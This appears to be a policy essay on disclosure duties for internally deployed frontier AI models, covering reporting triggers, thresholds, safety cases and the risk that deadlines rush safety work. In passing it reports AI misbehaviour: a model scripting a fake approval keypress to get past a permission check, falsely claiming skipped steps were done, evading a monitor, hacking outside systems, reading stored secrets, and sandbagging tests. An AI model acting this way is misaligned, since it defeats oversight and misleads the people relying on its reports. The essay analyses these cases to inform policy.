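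Employees are the other possible source. California protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of SB 53 or a serious danger to the public to the attorney general. These staff can also use a state hotline, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Illinois has similar protections, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The staff responsible for an internal-use assessment would probably be the first to know if it was missing, so the lack of protection in New York could matter more than the state's higher fines.

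### Federal action in 2026

The United States has no general federal duty to disclose a dangerous model. In an explainer of 16 September 2026, CNA described how existing laws might apply to particular incidents. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule has applied to Anthropic since it listed its shares in November. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads people about its safeguards.

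These laws can apply to internal use, but only when it has certain consequences. If a company finds alarming behaviour in a test and no data leaks, no investor loses money and no customer is harmed, it may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone. CNA mentioned one bill in Congress that would require developers to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill could cover unreleased models, but developers would have to report when the behaviour occurred rather than when training or internal use began. Another proposal would have the secretary of commerce seek evidence that companies were taking reasonable precautions.

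The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary agreements. An executive order of June 2026 provides for government access to models before release, but developers take part voluntarily, so it gives officials no right to see a model that a company does not release. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September is also voluntary.

The administration may add a reporting requirement. On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it until 1 February 2027 to make recommendations. MeriTalk (2026) reports that incident reporting is a central priority and that the group is considering making it mandatory. As an example of the need, Clayton cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during testing between May and August.

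Since that incident happened in testing, a rule written in response would presumably apply before release. It would also come after the event, as the states' incident reports do. Clayton said the government should be informed at each step without holding developers back. That could support regular reports on internal models, but it seems hard to reconcile with a deadline that stops work until the company has filed.

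Federal action could also remove some of the existing duties. CSIS notes that the government wants a national framework to override the states' differing laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress replaced the state laws with incident reporting alone, officials would no longer receive the quarterly summaries. These are the only documents in the table below that American developers must regularly send about the risks of internal use.

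| Rule and status | Trigger and deadline | Recipient | Content | Maximum penalty | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (revoked January 2025) | Planned or current training above 10^26 operations; continuing reports | Federal government | Training plans, security, test results | $10,000 or a year in prison | Yes |
| Commerce Department rule (never adopted) | Every quarter, for runs carried out or planned within six months | Commerce Department | Notice of the run, then answers to questions within 30 days | The same | Yes |
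| SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | Before training; again before use beyond training and evaluation | Public and attorney general | Safety protocol; the later assessment of possible harm | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Two weeks after the model meets 10^25 operations or the provider knows it will | European Commission | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Disputed |
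| EU Code of Practice, Model Report (voluntary) | By placing on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | AI Office | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | None under the Code | Only if the internal use counts as placing on the market |
| State transparency reports (California in force; New York from January 2027; Illinois enacted) | Before or at release | Public | Intended uses, restrictions and, for large developers, risk assessments | $1 million; $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | No |
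| State internal-use summaries (the same three states) | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | State agency, in confidence | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | Yes |
| State incident reports (the same three states) | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | State agency; also the attorney general in Illinois | Date, description and why the incident qualifies | The same | Yes, if the incident meets the definition |
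| State registration (New York and Illinois) | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | State agency | Company's identity, owners and contacts | $1,000 a day | Yes, but with no information about the model |

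## Whether the trigger can be defined as training grows more complex

Most of these rules work only if someone can date an event, such as the start of training or the first time staff use a model. Greenblatt objected that the details of an earlier deadline get harder to settle as companies train and deploy models in more complex ways. He gave this only a clause and no examples, but the objection is serious because a company can't meet a deadline, and a court can't enforce one, if nobody can work out when it fell.

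"Before training" and "before internal deployment" are easy to apply to a company that trains one large model and launches it once. Pretraining uses most of the computing power, and the company has to reserve a cluster for it, so the start is easy to identify. Staff then switch to the new model at roughly the same time. GPT-4, which OpenAI kept internal for six months before release, roughly fits this description, although OpenAI presumably saved and tried intermediate versions.

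### How training and use came to overlap

A company can now take one pretrained model and run reinforcement learning on it repeatedly to teach it different skills. Maheshwari and colleagues think this can matter as much as building a new generation of model. They would count an existing model as more capable if training on new environments made it substantially better at agentic work. For a model trained this way, "before training" could mean before pretraining, which might have started a year earlier, or before each round of reinforcement learning. It could also mean before the company adds new tasks to a round already under way.

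Staff also use checkpoints while training continues, so the stages no longer come in a fixed order. Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training several times after internal deployment began. Kwon and Casper explain that this happens more easily with internal models because no customers are building products on them and asking for them to stay the same. The company can train an internal model further every day, or split it into variants that develop separately. They imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, even though no single adjustment seemed worth reporting.

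Some variants come from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This takes far less computing power than training the larger model did, and a company may do it many times. A rule has to specify whether the result counts as a new model or a version of the old one. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose whether their internal models are distilled or otherwise adapted from public ones, which would at least let outsiders trace how the models are related.

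Developers also use models to build other models. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. OpenAI was therefore using one model internally while training another. If the law exempts research, a company could honestly claim the exemption for this work, even though an official could just as honestly classify it as operational use.

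Models now act on computer systems during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a pause of several weeks in the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for its pre-release models. During the pause, the company built a classifier that flags suspect behaviour, and designed it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most of the training then resumed, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand or update the classifier.

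The pause suggests that Anthropic saw a real risk in training, whether or not anyone was using the models for work. A disclosure deadline before training would be awkward to apply in this case, because most of the training was still running and the original start date had long passed. A legislator would have to decide whether reopening one environment counts as starting to train.

### What counts as internal deployment

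Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) similarly uses the term when a provider keeps a model or system within its own organisation.

Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks" within the company. These tasks materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure, and include writing training code, generating training data, evaluating models and doing safety research. They reject limiting the definition to models used "exclusively" inside the company, arguing that if a model can sabotage the training of its successor, it hardly matters whether customers can use it too. They prefer to call models that only the developer can access "unreleased models". They treat the special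 risks of those models, such as the theft of a system whose abilities outsiders have never assessed, as a related but separate subject.

Maheshwari and colleagues would instead require a report for any system that poses a higher risk than every system the developer has publicly deployed. The risk might be higher because the system is more capable, because it has fewer safeguards, or because the company trained it in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. They illustrate the training risk with a model that reasons in strings of numbers rather than in human language.

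The table applies the three definitions to some awkward cases.

| Case | Exclusive availability (Stix and colleagues) | Privileged tasks (Charnock and colleagues) | Higher risk than public systems (Maheshwari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten researchers use an unreleased checkpoint for AI experiments | Yes, as there is no minimum number of users | Yes | Yes, if it is riskier |
| Staff run a new model only in safety tests | Probably, because the testers have access | No, unless it also does privileged work | Yes, if it is riskier |
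| A released model, unchanged, writes training code | No | Yes | No, unless it has wider access than customers give it |
| Staff give an old, released model new tools or more computing time | Unclear | Yes, if it does privileged work | Not for one minor tool; yes for a substantial rise in risk |
| Staff use a released model with its safeguards removed | Unclear | Yes, if it does privileged work | Yes |
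| An unreleased model only analyses customers' behaviour | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if it is riskier |

The answers are unclear because Stix and colleagues define the deployment of a *system*, which includes the model and the prompts and databases around it. A released model without its safeguards could therefore be a separate system that only staff can use. This reading answers much of the complaint about "exclusively", but any change of prompt might then create a new system and a new duty to disclose.

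A more basic weakness of requiring exclusivity is that a company could escape the definition by giving one outside customer access. On a literal reading, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment once Anthropic gave it to its first early-access customers, although Anthropic's staff went on using it as before.

The privileged-tasks definition avoids this, but it leaves out models that are only being tested. A model does privileged work when it grades another model's answers, but not when its own answers are being graded. OpenAI was testing its research model's hacking ability when that model broke into Hugging Face. The model may well have had other jobs in the company, but that evaluation alone would not have made it an internally deployed model. Kwon and Casper's definition has the same gap, because it covers only systems that already perform useful work.

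Counting safety tests as internal deployment would create a circular duty. A company required to file before internal deployment could not test the model until it had filed, and could not report any results until it had tested. A workable rule would have to exempt testing from the main filing, perhaps in return for a short notice on how the company will contain the model during the tests.

The last case in the table is a version of an example from Kwon and Casper, who worry about a powerful internal model that studies users' emotions and relationships to keep them on a platform. Such a model could do serious harm without affecting AI development. Charnock and colleagues expect that companies will very likely use any exclusively internal model for privileged tasks, so the gap should be small in practice.

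Each definition also needs a lower limit. Read literally, "exclusive availability" covers a small program that sorts a company's email. Stix and colleagues therefore consider only highly advanced systems with broad abilities, though they concede that a few small systems can matter, including models that monitor other models for dangerous behaviour.

The choice of trigger matters for a case like Anthropic's. Its August 2026 report covers Model 2, which its staff use heavily, and Model 1. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 is broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even internally. Model 1 would count under exclusive availability as soon as anyone on the staff could use it, but under privileged tasks only if someone gave it such work. Maheshwari and colleagues let a company with several similar models report on the riskiest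 and explain in a note why the argument extends to the rest. For Model 1, that might mean a paragraph in a report about Model 2, which seems about right.

The privileged-tasks definition looks best for risks to AI development, because a company can't avoid it by releasing the model. But a model may change many times during a year of privileged work, and the definition doesn't specify which changes require another filing.

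### How many filings one model could require

Suppose a company pretrains one base model and starts four branches of reinforcement learning from it, for coding, research, cybersecurity and biology. It saves a checkpoint of each branch every week for the last twelve weeks of a quarter, and staff use every checkpoint.

| The duty applies to | Filings | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each checkpoint | 4 × 12 = 48 | New tools or uses for a checkpoint after its filing |
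| Each branch | 4 | Whatever the branch learns after its first checkpoint |
| Each base model | 1 | Everything the model learns in reinforcement learning |
| Each quarter | 1 | The chance to act earlier in the quarter, and any version the company has already withdrawn, unless the rule covers past versions |

Forty-eight filings would describe the models most completely, but officials would have to find the few important ones among many near-copies. If the company gave every checkpoint the 24-hour review that Mythos Preview received, the reviews would total 48 days over the 84-day period. Even if the company ran them in parallel, each branch's newest version would be under review for 12 of the 84 days. The number of filings also depends on how often the company gives staff a new checkpoint, which has little to do with risk. By giving staff only every fourth checkpoint, the company could cut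 its filings from 48 to 12 without training the models any differently.

Requiring a filing for each branch is a possible compromise, but the deadline is hard to set. If the filing is due at first internal use, the company would describe the weakest version of each branch and then train it for eleven more weeks. The company would also need to know what to do if it split the coding branch in two partway through training or combined it with the research branch. A filing for the base model would come even earlier, so it could describe the company's security and its plans for the four branches, but not what the cybersecurity branch had learned to attack.

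The quarterly report could cover all four branches at their most capable, but by then staff would have been using the first checkpoints for 77 days.

A company could also file once when staff first use any descendant of the base model, and again at the end of the quarter. But if the cybersecurity branch's capabilities jumped in week five, officials would not hear of it for another seven weeks. A rule meant to catch that jump needs some measure of how much a model has changed.

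### What a threshold could measure

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of operations a company uses in training, as the trigger. Companies can count it, and officials can roughly check it against the size of a cluster. This measure works well for deciding which developers a law covers but poorly for deciding when they should report again.

Suppose the base model in the example took 2 × 10^26 operations and each branch adds 10^25, or 5%. All four branches start above a threshold of 10^26, so none can cross it again, however much it learns. If the company then distils its best branch into a small model using another 10^25 operations, that training alone reaches only a tenth of the threshold, although the small model may be able to do much of the same work. A legislature could count the larger model's operations as well, but the rule might then also cover a start-up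 that had trained a small model on answers bought from another company's large model.

Better training methods also weaken the threshold. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 next year and 5 × 10^25 the year after. By then, a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Maheshwari and colleagues include this yearly reduction among the figures companies could report, which would help officials update the threshold.

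The training total also stays the same when a company lets an old model work longer on each task. Charnock and colleagues note that this extra computing power can raise a model's effective abilities far beyond what its training would suggest, and they argue that companies should disclose how much of it they devote to internal models.

Kwon and Casper suggest a different mechanical threshold, under which the duty would apply once the total computation used to run a model passes a limit. For the checkpoint that ten researchers share, nobody would have to decide whether ten people are enough, because only the total would matter. The limit also caps how much work a model can do before its developer has to report it. But a company that switches checkpoints every week might start from zero every week, so the rule would have to add together the use of all versions descended from one base model.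 It would also treat computation used to tidy spreadsheets the same as computation used to find security flaws.

A threshold based on capability tests comes closer to what people are worried about. But the tests that best measure a model's ability to do AI research may be approaching saturation, meaning that the strongest models score too high to be distinguished. Kwon and Casper warn that companies might train their models to pass, and Maheshwari and colleagues warn that a model might deliberately do badly to hide an ability. A company that tests its models late will also discover late that they have crossed the threshold, so the law would have to set a testing schedule as well as a score.

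Counting users is simpler but increasingly irrelevant. A threshold of 50 employees would exempt the ten researchers, even if each directed a hundred agents with access to the company's training code. The degree of autonomy is more informative. Charnock and colleagues would ask whether models generally work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering. A trigger based on the average could still miss an agent that ran alone all weekend if thousands of two-minute tasks brought the average down.

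A threshold that combines scale with autonomy can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's automatic rule covers "large-scale, fully autonomous research", and its own risk assessment described Mythos Preview as in extensive use as an autonomous agent, in work that included research and model training. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* guesses that Anthropic would not count this use, but says that counting it would not be far-fetched.

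According to Kwon and Casper, criteria based on what a model does target risk well but depend on reports that officials can't easily check, while mechanical thresholds are easy to check but may not track risk. A rule could use a mechanical threshold to decide who must report, and a criterion more closely tied to risk to decide when they must report again.

### Reporting when the last safety case fails

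Maheshwari and colleagues propose such a test of risk. They expect a company to hold a safety case for its internal use of AI, which argues that this use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available systems. Its argument covers three things: whether a model or an employee has the means to cause harm, the motive to do so, and the opportunity. The company then works through three questions:

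1. Does the system pose a higher risk than any the company has publicly deployed? If not, it needs no report beyond whatever the law requires anyway.
2. Does the last safety case still hold? If the means, motive or opportunity for harm has increased since the previous report, or a serious and unexpected incident has occurred, the company sends an update within 14 days. The update is comprehensive if the change significantly invalidates the safety case, and covers only the affected parts if the damage is partial. A company with no safety case has to write one.
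3. Have three months passed since the last report? If so, the company reports again, though it may largely repeat itself when little has changed.

The procedure works quite well when an old model is given new tools. One more tool, a bug fix or a new system prompt does not usually matter. Permission to change the company's training code might matter, because it gives the model a new opportunity to cause harm even though its weights are the same.

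It also addresses the problem of small changes that add up, because the company measures change from its previous report rather than from the previous checkpoint. No single score can measure a model's ability, but suppose one could, that a branch's score rises by 3% every week, and that a 10% rise requires an updated report. If the company compares each checkpoint with the one before, it never has to report, even though the score is 43% higher after twelve weeks. If it compares each checkpoint with the last version it reported, it has to report in weeks four, eight and twelve. The choice of baseline matters for any other measure of change too.

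This is a material-change report, which the developer can file after the change, so it doesn't set a deadline before internal use. In the example, staff could have received two newer checkpoints of a branch by the time the 14 days ran out. A regulator who wanted to comment before staff used the model would need a different rule.

How often the duty applies would depend partly on how the company argues that its model is safe. Maheshwari and colleagues expect that, as models become more capable, arguments that a model lacks the means to do harm will fail soonest. A company that relies on them should have to update its safety case often. A company that relies on strict access controls could train a much stronger model and claim that its safety case still held, though the rule requires an update when any one of the three factors gets worse.

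A vague safety case would also be harder to invalidate than a precise one. Finding that a monitor catches only 80% of test attacks would disprove the claim that "our monitor catches 95% of test attacks", but not necessarily the claim that "our monitoring is adequate". This gives a company a reason to write vaguely, which adds to Redwood Research's worry that emphasising safety cases will produce bad ones. Redwood accepts that a company could include a safety case in a broader risk report for others to criticise. That would probably help, since a critic could point out at the start that no finding would ever count against the argument.

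The company also decides whether its own case has failed. Anthropic had to make a similar judgment about Mythos Preview, because its 30-day promise applied once it determined that an internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond" those of its public ones. The company's system card described the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* shows that this could pass or fail the test, depending on whether "significant" describes the increase over earlier models or the absolute size of the risk. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, which found a strong case that Mythos Preview qualified, but the author was less sure.

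The deadline was just as flexible, because the discussion was due 30 days after Anthropic made its determination. If Anthropic made it on 24 February, when wide internal use began, the discussion was due on 26 March; if on 8 March, it was due on 7 April, the day Anthropic published. Anthropic therefore kept this promise if it took at least twelve days to reach a conclusion, and the policy did not require it to be quicker. It may have had good reason to be slow, since it later admitted that it had not known how much risk the model posed when internal deployment began.

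### Significant change or ninety days

Charnock and colleagues propose a similar rule for different reasons. They think there are probably "no discrete moments where it is natural to report", because internal models change continuously. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce and verify. Reports after changes may be more informative, but they could strain a company's staff and depend on the company monitoring itself. Charnock and colleagues would therefore require a report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

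They leave it to future work to define "significant change", but suggest that one way would be to ask whether the change invalidates the company's safety case. They also want companies to report any new privileged use of a model, even if they believe the existing safety case covers the risk. For example, a company that starts letting a model generate training data for its successor would have to report it. Under the procedure from Maheshwari and colleagues, the company might decide that the risk had not risen and not report it. It is easier to tell whether a model has started a new kind of work than whether a safety case still holds, so the added requirement would leave the company less discretion.

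The 90-day limit matters most when a company decides that nothing significant has happened. In the example with four branches, a company that saw no significant change in twelve weeks would still have to report six days later. Officials could then ask why the company did not count a quarter of training on the cybersecurity branch as a significant change.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that significant changes may be frequent and that the duty could "create corporate incentives for developers to rush or improperly report their internal use practices". They do not estimate how often such changes would occur. If each of the four branches passed a 10% threshold three times, as in the earlier calculation, the company would owe twelve updates in twelve weeks. It could reduce the burden by combining branches, and the updates could be short, since Maheshwari and colleagues would let companies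 cite recent tests that remain valid instead of repeating them. Even so, a company facing that many updates would be tempted to call fewer changes significant.

### Which problems better drafting can solve

Many of these difficulties come from loose wording. A legislature can choose between exclusive availability and privileged tasks. It can define first internal use as the first time anyone outside the team training a model uses it for work, which would count use by the ten researchers if they belong to another team. It can require companies to measure change from the last report and to group all descendants of one base model. It can set a deadline for deciding whether a model qualifies, perhaps seven days after first use.

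The 90-day rule should specify whether reporting a change restarts the clock. If a company reports a change on day 35, its next scheduled report would be due on day 125 if the clock restarts and on day 90 if it doesn't. Either date would work as long as everyone knew which applied.

Companies can repair some of these faults after they appear. Anthropic had revised its policy from version 3.0 to version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. The current wording, "significantly exceed", makes it clearer that the test is a comparison, though people can still disagree over "significantly". A legislature would take much longer to amend a statute, which is a reason to put such details in regulations that an agency can update.

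Drafting can't help in the same way when there is no distinct event to use as the trigger. Kwon and Casper point out that a model may go from experimental use to something the company relies on without any single moment of deployment. For example, a researcher might try it on a few bugs, her team might start using it for routine fixes, and some months later they might be unable to run their experiments without it. When several models call one another and modify shared code, it may also be unclear where one system ends and the next begins.

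Laws often draw sharp lines across gradual processes. Many countries use the number of days a person spends there to decide whether they owe tax as a resident, though the exact cutoff is arbitrary. A threshold for total computing power in use, or a fixed reporting date, would be arbitrary in the same way and would sometimes require a report too early or too late. That is tolerable if the company only has to send a short notice, but much harder to justify if it has to stop work until it has filed. The lack of a natural moment for reporting is therefore a stronger objection to deadlines before internal use than to periodic reports.

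Granting a model sensitive access permissions may be a better trigger than most. A model's abilities grow gradually, but somebody has to decide to let it read the company's research code, change that code or start a training run, and the company's systems can record the date. Stix and colleagues distinguish permissions to read, write and execute in much this way. A rule could require a notice when a model descended from a given base model first receives a permission on a short list. This trigger would cover both an old model with new tools and a new checkpoint in training, and the number of filings would not depend on how often the company saves checkpoints. It would not cover access that nobody granted, as when OpenAI's models read stored secrets inside the company, so developers would still have to report such incidents separately.

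## Whether an earlier deadline makes the safety work worse

Even a well-defined deadline could do harm if it made a company's safety work worse. Greenblatt put this first among his reasons for preferring a calendar schedule. Developers are usually in a hurry to release a model, so when the release has to wait for a document, everyone who wants the release presses the staff writing it to finish. Those staff can keep the release on schedule by running fewer tests or checking the results less carefully. The company may also temporarily move safety researchers onto the document from projects that would have reduced the danger more.

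This argument concerns blocking duties, which bar a company from taking some step until it has filed a report. It is weaker against clock-starting duties, which let the company take the step at once but require a report by a certain date, because the report doesn't delay anything valuable. Quarterly reports work in much the same way, except that the calendar sets the date.

Moving a blocking duty from release to internal use would probably increase the pressure. By release, staff have used the model for weeks and know many of its faults. Before internal use, hardly anyone has tried the new checkpoint, so the same report would need more fresh testing.

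Delaying internal use would also hold up the company's own research, including that of the people writing the report, whereas a late release mainly frustrates customers and sales staff. If Anthropic's figure of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview is anywhere near right, each day of waiting would lose a lot of work, though staff could keep using the previous model. A company may also put a dozen versions of a model into internal use for each one it releases, so the rush to finish a report would recur more often.

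### How long developers spend on testing

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had fitted its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch was stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient evaluation, including automated tests.

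Other companies have published model cards late. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one and published it about three weeks later.

No law required any of these documents at the time, so the pressure came only from the launch dates. When the launch date and the safety work conflicted, companies kept the date, which fits the rush argument. But companies sometimes accept a later release for the sake of safety work. OpenAI has acknowledged that its new safety reviews slow its releases.

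Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that staff under time pressure used the model extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model in that position could tamper with its own assessment. Anthropic doubted that this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, although that finding presumably relied in part on tests the model had helped to repair. It warned that while development schedules remain compressed, teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

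*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, criticizes the company for releasing models only a month or two apart and giving outside testers only days. Its author would probably not have objected to the release of Opus 4.6 if Anthropic had tested it properly.

Later documents contain mistakes that may or may not have come from haste. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, gave the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. The company corrected the summary on 25 June. The card is more than 300 pages long, and a document of that length would probably contain errors however slowly people wrote it.

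Anthropic reported more serious faults in April. While developing Mythos Preview, it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they made this model significantly more dangerous, but it wrote that the same rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic did not blame a lack of time, so the errors are only weak evidence that rushing makes safety work worse. But they do suggest that the company had little room for another demanding deadline.

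### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

The closest thing to a test of the argument is the review that Anthropic held before it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. The review blocked this valuable step for a fixed time, though it did not require Anthropic to tell outsiders anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important, overlooked detail.

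For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of internal tools such as its coding agent and let only a small group test it. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams carried out about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. They ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, including a variant in which they suppressed its ability to recognise that it was being tested. They checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. They also gave it a week of real requests that employees had made to coding agents, and security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights.

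Based on all its findings, the team recommended that the company's research leaders go ahead. It had found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to help steal the weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped.

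Anthropic later concluded that the review had missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only during monitored internal use. It counted a few dozen significant incidents during that use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one case, an early version tried to start another agent without permission checks, and the system blocked it. The model then started an agent with the normal checks and wrote a script that simulated the keypress that approves a command.

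The review failed partly because it was rushed. Anthropic acknowledged that the 24-hour limit encouraged staff to focus on the most blatant failures, and that they should have practised the tests on an earlier checkpoint. Its other explanations had more to do with how early the review took place. The automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, where much of the trouble occurred. Restricting the model to a few testers kept it away from most of the company's systems, but also meant that they saw it in fewer situations.

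Rare behaviour is particularly hard to find before wide use. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's completions (its individual responses). If a behaviour occurs independently in a proportion *p* of completions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* completions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*:

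- For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 completions, testers need about 30,000 completions.
- For behaviour that occurs once in 500,000, they need about 1.5 million. Anthropic found clearly dishonest behaviour even less often than this.

The real numbers would be higher, because test requests differ from real work and monitors miss things. A company could generate many more completions in a month than in a day, but it would still have to guess what employees would ask. Giving the reviewers more time would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

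Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. This counts against the strongest version of the argument about rushing, that holding up a step until a review is done makes the safety work worse overall. The day of testing was hurried, but it found several warning signs before wide internal use began, and it would not have happened without the review.

A duty to file a full system card at that stage would have been much more demanding. Six weeks after wide internal use began, Anthropic published its card and a separate alignment report of about 60 pages. If it had had to file both before that use began, it would have had to delay the use by up to six weeks or write something much less detailed.

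### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Evidence on deadlines themselves comes from the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997 and kept a 6-month deadline for priority applications, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency aimed to meet its deadlines for 90% of new drugs, though the law did not require it to. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

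Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied how review deadlines affected drug safety in a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to Harvard Magazine, they used approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that after the deadlines were introduced, approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before a deadline.

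They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Later event | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new black-box warning, the agency's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
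| The manufacturer discontinues at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of other drugs were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. But the interval is wide, so the true figure could be anywhere from under 3% to about 36%.

Staff at the agency challenged the accuracy of the data. The researchers corrected it, repeated the analysis and stood by their main conclusion, but the exact ratios are less certain than the direction of the effect. Drugs that are hard to assess may also take the longest to review, so they could be approved near the deadline and have more safety problems later even if nobody rushed. The comparison with drugs approved after their deadlines slightly reduces this concern, since that group would often include the hardest cases.

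These deadlines apply to a regulator reviewing another company's drug. An AI developer assesses its own model and has a commercial interest in a quick, favourable answer, so haste could do more damage. But the regulator's decision put the drug on the market, whereas a duty to inform lets the developer decide whether to proceed, so a poor report would do harm mainly by misleading the people who rely on it.

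The study also supports clock-starting duties less clearly than it might seem to. An application started a clock, but the agency's reviewers could miss the deadline, and the pressure on them came from having promised a date. A company that must report 30 days after internal use begins, or at the end of every quarter, would also have a date to meet, as Anthropic did in 2024, when it missed its own three-month deadline.

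### Ways to reduce the rush

A short notice takes much less time than a full assessment. Suppose a safety team has ten people who each work 60 days in a quarter, for a total of 600 person-days. A full assessment takes 30 person-days, an update takes five and a notice takes one. During the quarter the company releases one model and puts twelve versions into internal use.

| What the company has to file | Person-days | Share of the team's time |
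|---|---|---|
| A full assessment before the release | 30 | 5% |
| A full assessment before each internal use | 12 × 30 = 360 | 60% |
| One full assessment, then an update before each later internal use | 30 + 11 × 5 = 85 | 14% |
| A notice before each internal use | 12 × 1 = 12 | 2% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the rush argument depends on what the document must contain. A requirement that took 60% of the team's time would clearly displace other safety work, while one that took 2% probably would not. A notice would cover facts the company should already know, such as which systems the model can reach and who can shut it down. The company could not honestly say much in it about how the model behaves.

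Updates can also be short when a company has already set out the main argument. Anthropic's alignment report for Mythos Preview was a separate document of about 60 pages. In June, Anthropic covered the same subject in about five pages of the Mythos 5 card, because it could describe what had changed. By September, it needed only about three pages for Mythos 5.1, which still left room to report an important change. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

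Reusing earlier work works less well when a model differs greatly from its predecessors, and those are the models outsiders most need to know about. Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models when it assessed Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability was larger than usual. A company facing a deadline might be tempted to call such a model a modest change to write three pages instead of 60.

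Much of the safety work does not depend on the new model. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a researcher at METR, who spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That work would not fit into a 24-hour review, but a company can test its monitoring this way at any time, fix the faults, and rely on the results when it files for the next model. It can also practise its tests on an early checkpoint, as Anthropic now intends to do.

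A blocking duty might even improve the safety work over a few years, by giving the company a reason to hire. If the safety team is holding up a valuable model, its managers have a stronger case for more staff and computing power. A team whose report delays nothing has to compete for those resources with products that earn money. Carpenter and his colleagues made a case for staffing as the way to speed up drug reviews, and Psychiatric Times quotes their view that the agency could be just as efficient by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

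Drug-review deadlines give a reason for caution. The agency got money for reviewers along with its deadlines, but researchers still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Experienced AI safety researchers are also scarce, so in the short term a company that expands its reporting team may take them from its own research or from outside organisations.

Automation could supply some of the missing labour by running standard tests and assembling the results. These tasks take a lot of time, and people can spot-check the output. But the same pressure that encourages automation also leaves staff less time to check it, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. A rule could reasonably require the company to report which parts of an assessment the model under test helped produce.

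### Blocking a step or starting a clock

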